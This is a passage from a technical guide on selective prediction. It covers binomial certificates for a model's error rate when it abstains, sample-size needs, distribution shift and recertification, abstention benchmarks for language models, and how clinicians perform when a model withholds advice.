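2. Set aside calibration data, meaning labelled cases from the deployment source that played no part in training the model or fitting the score.
3. Choose the largest tolerable selective risk, written b here, and the tolerable chance of issuing a false certificate, δ.
4. List the candidate thresholds in advance and test them from strict to loose. At each one, count the answered cases, n, and the errors among them, k, and calculate an upper bound u on the true error rate. The threshold passes if u ≤ b.
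5. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed. If none passed, the model abstains on everything.

The bound u is the true error rate at which k or fewer errors in n cases would have a probability of exactly δ. It solves

Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(n, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i cases out of n. If there are no errors, this reduces to u = 1 − δ^(1/n). With δ at 5%, 20 answers without an error give a bound of 13.9%, so the model could still be wrong one time in seven. Certifying a 10% limit takes at least 29 error-free answers, a 5% limit takes 59, and a 1% limit takes 299.

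Suppose a hospital has 200 labelled scans and sets b at 10% and δ at 5%. The counts below are invented.

| Threshold | Answered | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 0 | 0% | 7.2% | passes |
| 0.90 | 70 | 2 | 2.9% | 8.7% | passes, and the hospital keeps it |
| 0.85 | 100 | 5 | 5.0% | 10.2% | fails, so testing stops |
| 0.80 | 140 | 6 | 4.3% | 8.3% | not tested |

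The threshold of 0.85 fails even though its observed error rate is half the limit. A model with a true error rate of 10% would make five or fewer errors in 100 answers 5.8% of the time, which is slightly above δ.

The hospital stops at the first failure, even though 0.80 would have passed, because every extra test gives an unsafe threshold another chance to pass by luck. With this rule, the hospital can end up with an unsafe threshold only if the strictest unsafe one on its list passes. The chance of that is at most δ however many thresholds are on the list.

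*Learn then Test* (2021) describes this method of testing settings one at a time in order, and it covers error measures in general, including ones that don't fall steadily as the threshold gets stricter. It also describes a version that starts from several points on the list and gives each an equal share of δ, so that one unlucky failure doesn't end the search. In one of six training runs in *SHIFT-JEV*, for example, the search ended when the strictest threshold failed at a 5% limit, although looser thresholds would have passed.

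### How conformal methods differ

Conformal prediction uses calibration data to build a set of labels for each input, which contains the right label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. That probability applies across all inputs, including those the model doesn't answer. If a designer lets the model answer only when the set has one label, the error rate among its answers can therefore exceed 10%. For example, suppose that out of 100 inputs, 40 get a single label and 10 get sets that miss the right label. All 10 misses could be among those 40, which would make the model wrong on a quarter of its answers.

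The Zitnik Lab used tissue slides to predict whether brain tumours had a mutation in the IDH gene. The error rate was meant to be at most 5%, but among the patients that standard conformal prediction selected as having the mutation, 9.6% of the predictions were wrong.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains why the usual conformal method can't set a threshold for selective risk. The method requires a quantity that only rises or only falls as the threshold changes, but selective risk can rise as the model answers less, as it did in the earlier table of ten inputs. The tutorial therefore uses the binomial bound and tests thresholds in order from strict to loose.

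When there are only two labels, abstaining amounts to returning both. *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention* (Casacuberta and Kanade, 2025) uses this to turn abstention rules into prediction sets with guarantees that hold overall and within overlapping groups, such as women and people over 70. These guarantees also cover everyone in a group, including those for whom the model abstains, so they don't limit the error rate among the answers it gives.

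A guarantee on average also differs from a certificate for one particular threshold. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) compares the two on 13,859 items that a language model extracted from 800 receipts, only 49% of them correctly. A rule designed to keep the average error rate within 10% accepted 32% of the items, with an average error rate of 9.6%. But when Gurram repeatedly divided the data into calibration and test halves, the error rate exceeded 10% in 47.5% of the divisions. A hospital with one calibration set and one threshold would therefore have had almost even odds of exceeding its limit. Binomial certificates, used with a simpler score, accepted 17% of the items but exceeded the limit in 3% of the divisions.

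### Mistakes that invalidate a certificate

Gurram also measured three ways the calculation can go wrong. Items from the same receipt tend to be right or wrong together, so the calibration set gave only about as much information as half as many independent items. Under a stricter certificate that treated each receipt as a single case, the model accepted only 6% of the items. A hospital with several scans of each patient has the same problem, and the simplest remedy is to use one scan per patient.

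The most damaging mistake was fitting a flexible score and choosing its threshold on the same data. This raised the error rate to 12.7%, and the rate exceeded the limit in 95% of the divisions. Fitting the score on one half of the calibration data and setting the threshold on the other half brought the average error rate back below 10%.

Tied scores can make a certificate impossible to get, though they don't make it false. A threshold has to accept all the items with a given score or none of them. A processing fault left one of Gurram's signals at zero for every item, which cut the number of distinct scores from 1,702 to 257. The smallest set Gurram could test contained 245 items and had an error rate of 11.4%, so no threshold could pass.

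### How many labelled cases a certificate needs

Even a correct procedure may not produce a certificate. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate in advance how likely a team is to get one, given the number of answered calibration cases and the true error rate among them. They express the error limit as a target precision, their term for selective accuracy, so a 90% target means a 10% error limit.

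Suppose the true error rate is 5% and δ is 5%. With 179 answered cases, a threshold can pass with up to 11 errors. The model would make about nine on average, and the chance of 11 or fewer is about 80%. When a team certifies several groups together, each group gets an equal share of δ and needs more cases for the same 80% chance:

| Groups | True error rate | Answered cases needed in each group |
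|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

Going from one group to fifty multiplies the requirement for each group by 2.5. Raising the true error rate from 5% to 9% multiplies it by 30. A standard approximation explains the difference. With r as the true error rate,

n ≈ ((z₁√(b(1 − b)) + z₂√(r(1 − r))) / (b − r))².

Here z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of success, and z₁ grows as each group's share of δ shrinks, but only from 1.64 for one group to 3.09 for fifty. The formula divides by the square of b − r, the gap between the limit and the true error rate, so shrinking that gap from five percentage points to one by itself multiplies n by about 25. By this formula, a single group with a 9% error rate needs over 5,000 answered cases, far more than each of fifty groups with a 5% error rate.

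A team short of labels should therefore try to widen the gap between r and the limit before it gives up on separate groups. A better score or a stricter threshold lowers r, although a stricter threshold also leaves fewer answered cases to count. The team could also accept a higher limit if the harm from the extra errors is tolerable.

Priye and colleagues illustrate this with four existing models. The table gives the share of cases each model could answer with a certificate, first with one certificate for all cases and then with a separate one for each category.

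| Task | Categories | 70% target | 80% target | 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing software tools | 4 | 100% / 84% | 79% / 41% | 17% / 9% |
| Blocking toxic comments | 5 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 91% | 97% / 85% |
| Classifying skin lesions | 7 | 100% / 81% | 100% / 72% | 52% / 46% |
| Recommending films | 18 | 100% / 86% | 65% / 47% | 32% / 4% |

The skin-lesion model is right 86% of the time, so it can answer every case at an 80% accuracy target but only about half at 90%. Certifying groups of lesion types separately doesn't always reduce coverage. When the seven types were merged into five groups, setting a threshold for each group let the model answer 58% of cases at the 90% target, more than with a single certificate.

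### Small groups

The 450 cases in the table are cases the model answered. If a group makes up 1% of patients and the model answers for half of that group, a hospital would have to label about 90,000 randomly chosen patients to get 450 answered cases from the group. Seeking out patients from the group would reduce this to about 900.

In *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, Li and Yu (2026) set a 5% limit on the share of severe cases that a skin cancer model would send to routine follow-up. They could certify that limit for severe cases overall and for melanoma, which had 302 cases. For squamous cell carcinoma, a rarer cancer, the model made no such errors in 42 cases, but the upper bound on the error rate was 21.6%, so they refused the certificate. Much of that bound came from testing many candidate rules at once, but 42 cases were too few even for a single test with δ at 5%, which would have given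 a bound of 6.9%.

Testing fewer candidate rules reduces the number of cases needed to certify one. To certify any of their candidate rules at a 1% error limit on a set of chest X-rays, Li and Yu needed at least 1,233 severe cases without an error, but 459 if they chose one candidate beforehand. They had 366 severe cases, which was too few for either approach.

Another option is to merge small groups, and Priye and colleagues tested ways to do it. When they knew the true error rates, planning the merged groups raised the average share of cases answered by 16 percentage points over groups of roughly equal size. When they estimated the error rates from limited data, the gain fell to half a point. Proposing groupings on one part of the data and choosing among them on another raised the gain to six points, but the median gain over randomly ordered groups of balanced size was zero. Giving a larger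 share of δ to groups that were close to passing was more promising.

The statistically best grouping may also be meaningless to the people it affects. A certificate for "patients over 80 and patients with pacemakers" doesn't show that the model is safe for either group alone. Priye and colleagues recommend keeping legally defined or fairness-sensitive groups separate. In their test on requests to a virtual assistant, forbidding merges across 18 areas of use lowered coverage by 17 to 25 percentage points and left fewer than six areas, on average, with any certified answers. People in an uncertified group get no automatic answers, even if the model would have been accurate for them.

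### What a shift does to a certificate

A certified error rate applies only to data from the same source as the calibration data. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* tested a fixed abstention rule on images from a different dataset. The model abstained more often, answering 11.5% of cases instead of 32.4%, but this only partly offset the shift, and its error rate on the cases it answered rose from 2.1% to 7.0%.

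Priye and colleagues ran a controlled version with the virtual assistant. When 30% of requests were out of scope, meaning that they matched none of the tasks the assistant could handle, the old thresholds gave a precision of 0.753, below the 0.90 target.

If the designer knows how the mix has changed, reweighting the calibration data can fix this. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* gives the example of a model calibrated on equal numbers of infants and adults, then used where 95% of patients are adults. Each case gets a weight equal to its age group's frequency at deployment divided by that group's frequency in the calibration data, which is 1.9 for adults and 0.1 for infants. To keep the binomial test exact, the designer can instead discard cases at random until the mix matches deployment. With 100 infants and 100 adults, this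 keeps every adult and about five infants, and loses nearly half the labelled data.

For the virtual assistant, exact reweighting restored precision to 0.935 but cut coverage to 0.455. The method requires knowing the true change in the mix, which a designer usually has to estimate. With estimated weights, coverage was 0.687, but precision was 0.867, still below the target.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, also found that results differed greatly between known and estimated weights. Their method is designed to certify a minimum coverage as well as the error rate, because a model can meet any error limit by abstaining on nearly everything. In 1,024 simulated settings, it issued 583 certificates with known weights and 8 with estimated weights, all of them correct. On real data, where the questions changed from Wikipedia to news articles, it issued no certificates.

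In a conditional shift, the inputs look the same as before, so every weight is 1 and reweighting changes nothing. Priye and colleagues simulated this by turning some of the model's confident right answers into errors. When they changed 5% of these answers, fresh labels restored precision to 0.913, but coverage fell by about half, to 0.517. When they changed 10%, they couldn't certify any threshold even with fresh labels. This is expected because a model that is wrong on a tenth of its most confident answers has no margin below a 10% error limit.

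Operators also need to detect when fresh labels are needed. A monitor that labelled 5% of traffic detected a 2.5% conditional shift in only 11.3% of cases within 2,000 probes. Changes in how often each answer occurs are much easier to detect. *SHIFT-JEV* caught 95% to 99% of these when the whole stream had changed, by comparing the frequencies of the model's recent answers with their usual levels. Detectors based on confidence or on distance from the training data caught at most 1%. The frequency check uses only the model's outputs, so it would miss a conditional shift that left them unchanged.

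When conditions drift slowly, a designer can give recent cases more weight, but this limits how much evidence can accumulate. If each case counts 1% less than the next newer one, the calibration data is equivalent to at most about 199 equally weighted cases, however many the hospital collects. That is only slightly more than the 179 a single group needs in the favourable example.

### Recertifying with new labels

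SHIFT-JEV is a system for language models that choose from a fixed list of options. When a labelled batch arrives from a new source, the system tries to improve the model, keeps the update only if accuracy rises on held-out cases, and certifies a separate threshold for that source on 160 other labelled cases. Until that threshold is certified, the system applies the stricter of two existing thresholds to unfamiliar inputs, with no guarantee for the new source.

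With a 10% error limit, the smaller model went from answering nothing on one new set of requests to answering 44.5% of them, with an error rate of 4.5%. It still answered nothing on a set of banking questions. It answered about five of 400 test items on financial news and got two wrong. Its error rate on the original tasks was 11.6%, also over the limit. The larger model did better on the original tasks but was wrong on about six of its 22 answers on financial news. *SHIFT-JEV* calls certification on 160 cases fragile, and those 160 include the cases on which the model abstains.

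Counting how often a system exceeds its error limit can also be misleading. The full system never exceeded a 5% limit in 27 tests of the smaller model under shift, but only because it abstained on every shifted input.

StratCP, the Zitnik Lab's method for medical models, doesn't update the model. It first selects patients whose predictions doctors can act on, while limiting the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of wrong predictions among those selected. It defers the other patients to the doctor and gives a set of possible diagnoses for each. Deferred patients tend to be harder cases, so StratCP builds their sets using only calibration patients it would also have deferred.

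For IDH mutations, 4.6% of StratCP's selected predictions were wrong, within the 5% limit that standard conformal prediction had exceeded. In a task with 39 eye conditions, both methods stayed within the limit, but StratCP selected about 119 patients on average and the standard method about 98. Of the brain tumour patients StratCP selected as likely to survive at least 18 months, 95.4% did, compared with 77.7% of those chosen by the model's top prediction alone.

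StratCP's limit holds on average over possible samples, so a particular hospital can exceed it, as in Gurram's experiment. StratCP also requires labelled calibration data from the setting where the model will be used. For a hospital whose data are stable, StratCP is more useful than SHIFT-JEV because it narrows down the diagnosis for deferred patients. A hospital that expects new scanners or new kinds of patient also needs SHIFT-JEV's monitoring and repeated certification, with far more than 160 labels each time.

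The most important cases may have too few new labels. When Li and Yu moved a model for diabetic eye disease to a second dataset, they had only 65 severe cases for the safety test. The model made no serious errors on them, but the upper bound on its serious error rate was still 13.2%.

### What to write on the certificate

A person who relies on a certificate needs to know:

- **The system:** the versions of the model and the score, and the threshold.
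- **The data:** where the calibration cases came from, who labelled them, how many patients they represent, and how many answers and errors there were.
- **The date:** when the team collected the cases, and when it will test again.
- **The claim:** the error limit, the chance of a false certificate, and the coverage.
- **The groups:** which ones passed separately, which ones failed, and which ones nobody tested.
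- **The exclusions:** the shifts that would void the certificate.

A certificate for the invented hospital above might read: "At a threshold of 0.90, version 3 of the model is wrong on at most 10% of the chest scans it answers. We tested it on scans from 200 patients at this hospital from March to May 2026. It answered 70 and made 2 errors. Our procedure issues a false certificate at most 5% of the time. We did not test men and women separately, and we had too few patients under 18 to certify the model for them. This certificate does not cover other hospitals, new scanners, new diseases, or changes in the mix of patients or in how we diagnose or treat them. We will test again in September 2026, or sooner if any of these change."

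## Testing whether abstention still works when the data change

The certificate for the invented hospital doesn't cover other hospitals, new scanners or new diseases. Some of these will probably come up anyway if the model is used for a few years, so a team should check beforehand how well its abstention rule works on them. The usual test doesn't show this because it picks test cases at random, so scans from the same hospital, and often the same machine, end up in both the training set and the test set.

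### A test plan

To imitate unfamiliar data, the team can hold out whole sources:

1. Choose some hospitals, time periods, devices or patient populations, and keep all their cases out of training, score fitting and threshold setting.
2. Set the threshold on familiar data, as the team would have to do before a real deployment.
3. Collect the right answers for each held-out source, including for cases on which the model abstains, and draw the risk-coverage curve.
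4. Compare the curve with the best possible ordering of the same answers, which ranks every right answer above every wrong one, and with a random ordering, which gives about the same selective accuracy at every coverage.
5. Check whether coverage at the fixed threshold is lower on sources where the model is less accurate.
6. Make familiar inputs worse in steps, for example by blurring scans or deleting measurements, and check that coverage falls as accuracy falls. Include a harmless change, such as light compression, which should leave coverage roughly where it was.

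A team with data from five hospitals can train five times, each time leaving out a different hospital and testing on it. If the data cover several time periods, the team should hold out the most recent one, because a deployed model only gets later data. A new hospital usually has both different scanners and different patients, so testing each difference separately can show which one causes the trouble. A team can't hold out a disease that doesn't exist yet, so the closest substitute is to remove a known disease from the training data, as the CheXseen researchers did.

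The table shows invented results for a model whose threshold the team set at its home hospital.

| Test source | Accuracy when answering everything | Coverage at the fixed threshold | Selective accuracy | Best possible at that coverage | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home hospital | 90% | 80% | 96% | 100% | 60% |
| New scanner | 80% | 60% | 94% | 100% | 70% |
| Second hospital | 80% | 80% | 82% | 100% | 10% |
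| Children | 60% | 80% | 66% | 75% | 40% |

The last column compares the score with a perfect ordering. At the home hospital, a perfect ordering would raise accuracy by 10 points, from 90% to 100%, and the score raises it by 6.

Abstention still works on the new scanner. The model is less accurate overall there, but it abstains twice as often, so its accuracy on the cases it answers hardly changes.

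The results at the second hospital show three signs that abstention is failing. First, abstaining on a fifth of the cases raises accuracy by only two points, so the curve is nearly flat. Second, many errors have high scores, and a stricter threshold won't remove the most confident ones unless it removes nearly everything else. A quick way to check for this is to measure the error rate among the highest-scoring tenth of answers. Third, the model still answers 80% of cases, although it makes twice as many errors as at the original hospital.

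For children, the score still ranks answers fairly well, but the threshold is much too loose. Because only 60% of the answers are right, even a perfect ordering would reach just 75% accuracy at this coverage. A stricter threshold would help here, but the second hospital needs a better score or model.

Labelling the abstained cases matters most when somebody else built the model. Rabanser's *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) shows that a dishonest developer can manipulate a model's uncertainty to deny people service while keeping its accuracy high. If the labels show that nearly all the withheld predictions were correct, the abstentions were needless and perhaps deliberate.

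In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared many measures of uncertainty on shifted data. They found that recalibrating a trained model was not enough to keep its uncertainty estimates reliable, and that ensembles gave more reliable estimates. WILDS later provided datasets for testing models on shifted data.

### The gap to the best possible curve

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, turn the comparison with a perfect ordering into a formula. Let a be the model's accuracy when it answers everything. At coverage c, the best possible selective accuracy is

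- 1 if c ≤ a;
- a/c if c > a.

The gap is this figure minus the actual selective accuracy. In the table of ten inputs near the start, a is 70%. At 40% coverage, the best possible selective accuracy is 100% and the actual one is 75%, so the gap is 25 points. At 80% coverage, the best possible is 87.5% and the actual is 75%, so the gap is 12.5 points. At full coverage the gap is always zero, since the order of the answers no longer matters.

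Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five causes:

- **Ambiguity:** even the best possible model would get some of the answered cases wrong. Asking several people to label the same cases gives an idea of how many.
- **A weak model:** it gets cases wrong that a better model would get right.
- **Poor ranking:** the score puts wrong answers above right ones.
- **Chance:** a small test set gives a noisy curve.
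- **Practical problems:** these are mainly imperfect training and shifts in the data.

A large gap doesn't always mean that the score is bad, because a perfect ordering requires hindsight. For the ambiguous shadow described earlier, no score can predict which answers will be right. Rabanser and Papernot measured the gap for a small language model on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions. Averaged over all coverages, it was 0.107 on the whole test, 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the quarter with the noisiest questions.

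A team can check whether the ranking is at fault by training a second model, a judge, to predict errors from the first model's internal features. If the judge predicts errors better than the model's own confidence does, the features contain useful information that the confidence score leaves out. On CIFAR-100, a set of photos in 100 classes, a judge predicted errors clearly better than a single model's confidence did, but barely better than an ensemble's. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant, made the probabilities more realistic but left the gap almost unchanged, because it hardly changes how the answers rank by confidence.

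The five causes make a good checklist, but they don't add up exactly to the gap. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the causes overlap, and their upper limit on the gap can fail as written. Suppose a model answers "disease" for everyone in a population where each patient has a 30% chance of being ill. At 30% coverage, the best possible selective accuracy is 100% and the model's is 30%, a gap of 70 points. Their definitions assign 30 points to ambiguity and none to the weak model or the ranking. The weak-model term would account for the missing 40 points if it measured the accuracy lost compared with the best possible classifier, which would answer "no disease" for everyone and be right 70% of the time.

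Rabanser and Papernot tested shifts with CIFAR-10C, which applies 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, to small photos at five levels of severity. The curve fell further below the best possible one as the damage got worse. A change of hospital also contributed to the gap on Camelyon17, the WILDS dataset of tissue slides. They conclude that under such shifts, abstaining no longer separates easy inputs from hard ones.

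However, some of this growth follows automatically from a higher error rate. If the score orders inputs at random, the gap at low coverage equals the model's overall error rate, so the gap doubles when that rate rises from 10% to 20%, even though the score is no worse. The share of possible gain in the earlier table corrects for this. A team should report it next to the gap to show whether the model got worse, the score got worse, or both.

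### A warning from intensive care

It makes sense to run the whole test on familiar data first, because abstention can work poorly even there. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) examines models that predict which of 25 conditions an intensive care patient has. The training and test patients were different people from the same medical centre. Some models used health records, some used chest X-rays, and three used both. Each model abstained when its predicted probability for a condition was near 50%, meaning it was highly uncertain.

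MedFuse, which uses both sources, had an average AUC of 0.739 when it answered for everyone. With abstention, its AUC averaged 0.705 over a range of thresholds. The other four models also did worse with abstention.

The effect of abstention differed greatly between conditions. It raised the AUC from 0.817 to 0.872 for respiratory failure, which 28% of patients had, but lowered it from 0.855 to 0.676 for diabetes with complications, which 12% had. Lechuga López and colleagues attribute this to poor calibration for patients who have the condition. MedFuse's average calibration error was about 2% over all patients but 49% among patients with the condition, and abstention worked worst for the conditions where the error among those patients was highest.

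But these figures don't show that the model made more errors on the patients it answered for. Suppose 20 patients each have a 40% risk of a disease, and 8 of them have it. Another 80 patients each have a 2.5% risk, and 2 of them have it. A model gives every patient exactly the right risk, abstains on the first 20 because their risk is closer to 50%, and answers "no disease" for the other 80.

| | Answers for all 100 | Abstains on 20 |
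|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 2.5% |
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Sick patients told "no disease" | 10 | 2 |

Abstaining cuts the error rate to a quarter, but the AUC falls to the level of guessing because the remaining patients all have the same predicted risk and the model can't rank them. The model is perfectly calibrated, yet measuring its calibration on only the ten sick patients would give a large error, because their average predicted risk is only about 33%.

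For uncommon conditions, a falling AUC may come from the abstention rule itself. Abstaining when the predicted risk is near 50% removes the patients the model rightly suspected were sick, so the sick patients who remain are mostly those it judged healthy. They get a false all-clear, and nobody looks at them again. A team that wants to find sick people should therefore measure how many the model misses among the patients it classifies, as well as the overall error rate.

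When MedFuse was trained with more weight on the rarer outcomes, its average AUC with abstention rose to 0.764, compared with 0.742 for the same weighting without abstention. Across the models, though, the gains for individual conditions were rarely statistically significant.

### Removing two thirds of a video

Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested a model on familiar inputs with some of the evidence removed. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos and stated its confidence in each answer, first with up to 18 frames from each video and later with only 6. Its median confidence was 0.9 both times, and Ortiz concludes that its stated confidence doesn't reveal when the model lacks evidence.

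| | Up to 18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when answering everything | 76.4% | 72.6% |
| Average confidence | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Coverage at a threshold of 0.71 | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Selective risk at that threshold | 9.4% | 9.3% |

The table is more reassuring than that conclusion. Confidence should follow the chance of being right, whereas Ortiz expected it to fall roughly in line with the number of frames. Losing two thirds of the frames lowered accuracy by only about four points, presumably because many frames showed much the same thing, and average confidence fell by about three points. The safeguard worked as it should, because coverage dropped by ten points and the error rate among the answers stayed the same.

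On descriptive questions, such as what or where something is, coverage stayed at 81% while selective risk rose from 7.4% to 13.6%. The model made 11 errors instead of 6, too few to be sure the increase is real. The pooled figures don't show the increase because errors on the other questions fell from 12 to 4 as the model answered fewer of them.

Ortiz also ran a version that used the probability the model gave to its chosen option instead of its stated confidence. With six frames taken only from the second half of each video, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 78.7%, but the average probability stayed at 0.87. This is better evidence of a blind spot than the first experiment, because the model received no frames from the first half.

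Strong image compression was the one change in this test that did little harm, raising the error rate by only 0.6 points. Ortiz recommends that operators monitor the input itself, including the number of frames and how much of the video they cover. This takes few resources and works whether or not the model's confidence changes.

*Answer, Clarify, or Abstain* tested four medical models that answer questions about images by giving them damaged images, garbled text, or images that didn't match the text. Performance dropped sharply, and the usual uncertainty signals were only weakly related to whether an answer was right. A small network that used the models' internal features ranked the answers better, raising the AUC by up to 6 to 8 points, and needed fewer than 500 labelled cases to adapt. The researchers also let the model request a clearer input when the one it has is damaged, so that a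 blurred scan can be retaken and a sharp but difficult one can go to a doctor.

### Language models

Holding out a source is much harder with a language model. Few people outside the developer know what was in its training data, and there is so much of it that it's hard to name a topic it lacks. Testers can still use events from after the training data ends or private documents that were never online. They can also delete a fact needed to answer an ordinary question. The model should abstain on that question too, although it is unanswerable rather than unfamiliar.

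*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. One example asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but omits the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise, have no known answer, depend on personal opinion, leave the user's intention unclear, or concern facts that have changed since the model was trained. A reply counts as an abstention if it declines to give a definite answer, for instance by asking for the weight.

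A test of 20 models measured recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a medical set. Larger models were hardly better than small ones. Two models trained to reason step by step abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even though this training improves accuracy on answerable problems. When a question left out a necessary fact, these two models often made it up.

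Reasoning models frequently expressed doubts in their written reasoning that they left out of their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models distinguish internally between solvable and unsolvable problems but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. If so, a score computed from a model's internal features might catch errors that are not apparent from its final answers. A simpler remedy, instructions that described when to abstain, also raised recall in AbstentionBench without causing many more needless abstentions.

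The questions about changed facts in AbstentionBench come closest to testing models on unfamiliar inputs. On one dataset of such questions, models that were more accurate on the answerable questions tended to abstain less on the outdated ones. The models tested are now old, including GPT-4o and o1, and the language model that judged their replies agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. The rankings have surely changed since, but the design is still useful, especially where it pairs a question with a copy that lacks the facts needed to answer it.

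Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, built such pairs from medical exam questions by having a language model delete details that the answer depends on. They tested each version with and without "abstain" among the options. Adding the option generally raised the models' uncertainty far more than deleting the details did, although a missing symptom should matter more than the format of the question.

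Human reviewers then checked a sample of the questions with missing details and judged that the model should have abstained on 78% of them. It abstained on only 13% of those. When it did abstain, the reviewers agreed 71% of the time. These percentages could have come from a sample as small as 49 questions, with the model abstaining on 5 of the 38 where it should have, so the 13% is a rough figure. Even if the true rate were three times as high, the model would still confidently answer most of the questions on which it should abstain.

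Another way to test a language model is to count how often it guesses when it doesn't know a fact. The testing firm Artificial Analysis does this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of all those it failed to answer correctly:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + abstentions).

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of those it doesn't answer correctly. It is easy to confuse with selective risk, the share of the model's answers that are wrong, but the two can rank models differently. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets 6 wrong, and abstains on 4. Its hallucination rate is 60%, and its selective risk is about 6%. Another model gets 40 right, gets 6 wrong, and abstains on 54. Its hallucination rate is 10%, and its selective risk is about 13%. A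 model that abstained on every question would have a hallucination rate of zero.

The rate also doesn't separate unfamiliar inputs from other causes of failure. A model may fail on a question because the event happened after its training data ended, the fact was rare in that data, or it confused two people with similar names. To separate the first cause from the others, a team could turn off web search and ask equally difficult questions about events shortly before and shortly after the end of the training data. If the model answers both sets equally often but gets far more of the later ones wrong, it isn't abstaining in response to unfamiliarity.

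## Handing the abstained cases to people or a safe fallback

Most evaluations of selective prediction estimate the fallback's performance from old records. Researchers take the model's answers and people's unaided answers to the same cases, and count the person's answer wherever the model would have abstained. If the model answers 80% of cases and gets 95% of those right, and people working alone get 85% of the rest right, the combined accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 85% = 93%. This method assumes that someone who knows the model has abstained decides as they would with no model.

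### Doctors whose AI adviser goes quiet

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The condition has three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, a chronic lung disease. A patient can have any combination of the three, and each has its own standard treatment, so clinicians make three separate decisions for every patient.

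The researchers built 45 cases from patients' records, and each clinician worked through nine of them online. The first three came without AI predictions. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of a model's predictions and 134 to use a version that withheld some. The second group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each withheld prediction.

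No score decided when to abstain. The researchers used the known diagnoses to pick 28 of the model's 135 predictions, nearly all of them wrong, and included a few right ones because a real score would make mistakes too. The experiment therefore tests how people react to abstentions under almost ideal conditions. These are the clinicians' results on the 28 decisions concerned:

| | No AI | Bad predictions shown | Bad predictions withheld |
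|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False alarms | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |

(Missed diagnoses and treatments are shares of the conditions that were present, and false alarms and unneeded treatments are shares of those that were absent.)

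Bad advice greatly reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, the study's preregistered main outcome, and withholding the advice restored it almost completely. But the mix of errors changed, because clinicians diagnosed a condition less often when advice about it was withheld. They raised fewer false alarms and missed more cases, though the rise in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, was not statistically significant.

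The rise in missed treatments, from 31% to 42%, was significant. A simulation based on unaided decisions would have predicted 31 missed treatments for every 100 conditions that needed treatment, 11 fewer than actually occurred. Withholding the bad predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. For respiratory failure, the missed treatments may be the more important errors to eliminate, since leaving a patient untreated can do more harm than treating one unnecessarily.

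Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may take the model's abstention on pneumonia as a sign that the patient doesn't have it. To pass a check before continuing, they had to choose the statement that the model "may or may not believe" the patient has the condition, but they may have forgotten this six cases later. The other explanation is availability bias, the tendency to give more weight to whatever comes to mind easily. If the screen shows scores for heart failure and COPD, those two are easier to think of than pneumonia.

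Experience with decision-support tools may help. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used one and by only 2 points among those who had. But the experienced group was small, and its members were older and more often physicians, so it's unclear whether experience explains the difference.

Another reason for caution is that the study was an online survey with no real patients and little training for the clinicians. The cases without AI also always came first, so tiredness could have contributed to the later misses, which rose by about the same amount in both groups. However, clinicians missed slightly fewer treatments in the later cases when the model's predictions were good, which presumably wouldn't have happened if they had simply stopped paying attention.

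A model using a real score would also withhold far more good advice. The other 107 predictions were right 91% of the time, and seeing them raised treatment accuracy from 76% to 81% in the group that saw everything. Withholding bad predictions improved treatment accuracy by about the same amount, from 50% to 55%. In the earlier example of 10,000 scans, only 258 of the 1,250 answers the model withheld were wrong. A hospital that used that model to advise doctors on every scan would hide nearly four right answers for each wrong one, and the doctors might do better seeing all the answers.

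### What to show the person who takes over

In an experiment with wildlife photographs, people did better when they knew the model had abstained. For *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people whether pictures from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person judged 80 pictures on which the model had abstained, 20 with each of four messages. The pictures were chosen so that the model's own guess was right for exactly half.

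| Message | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model abstained | 61.9% |
| The model's guess | about 57% |
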